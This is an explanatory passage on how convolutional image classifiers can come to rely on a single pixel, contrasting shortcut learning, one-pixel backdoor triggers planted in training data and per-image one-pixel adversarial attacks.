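Wu and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, chose a pixel position and a colour for each class and recoloured that pixel in every training image of the class. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and did little better than untrained networks on unaltered test photographs. A convolutional network can therefore learn, through ordinary training methods, to base its decision on a single pixel if that pixel's colour predicts the class in the training data.

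Tampering with training data can also make a network depend on one pixel. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes backdoor attacks that plant a one-pixel trigger in the data, so that the network gives a chosen label whenever the trigger is present. These attacks often leave accuracy on clean images intact, in which case an ordinary test would not reveal them.

Neither experiment shows that networks learn such shortcuts from ordinary photographs. In CIFAR-10, no pixel has the same telltale colour in every picture of a dog, so relying on one pixel would not reduce the training error to the same extent. The planted pixels also work differently from the changes in a one-pixel attack. A shortcut or trigger works on many images with the same position and colour because it appeared in many training images. A one-pixel attack searches for a new position and colour for each photograph, usually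 a combination that did not appear in training, and on most photographs it finds none that fools the network.
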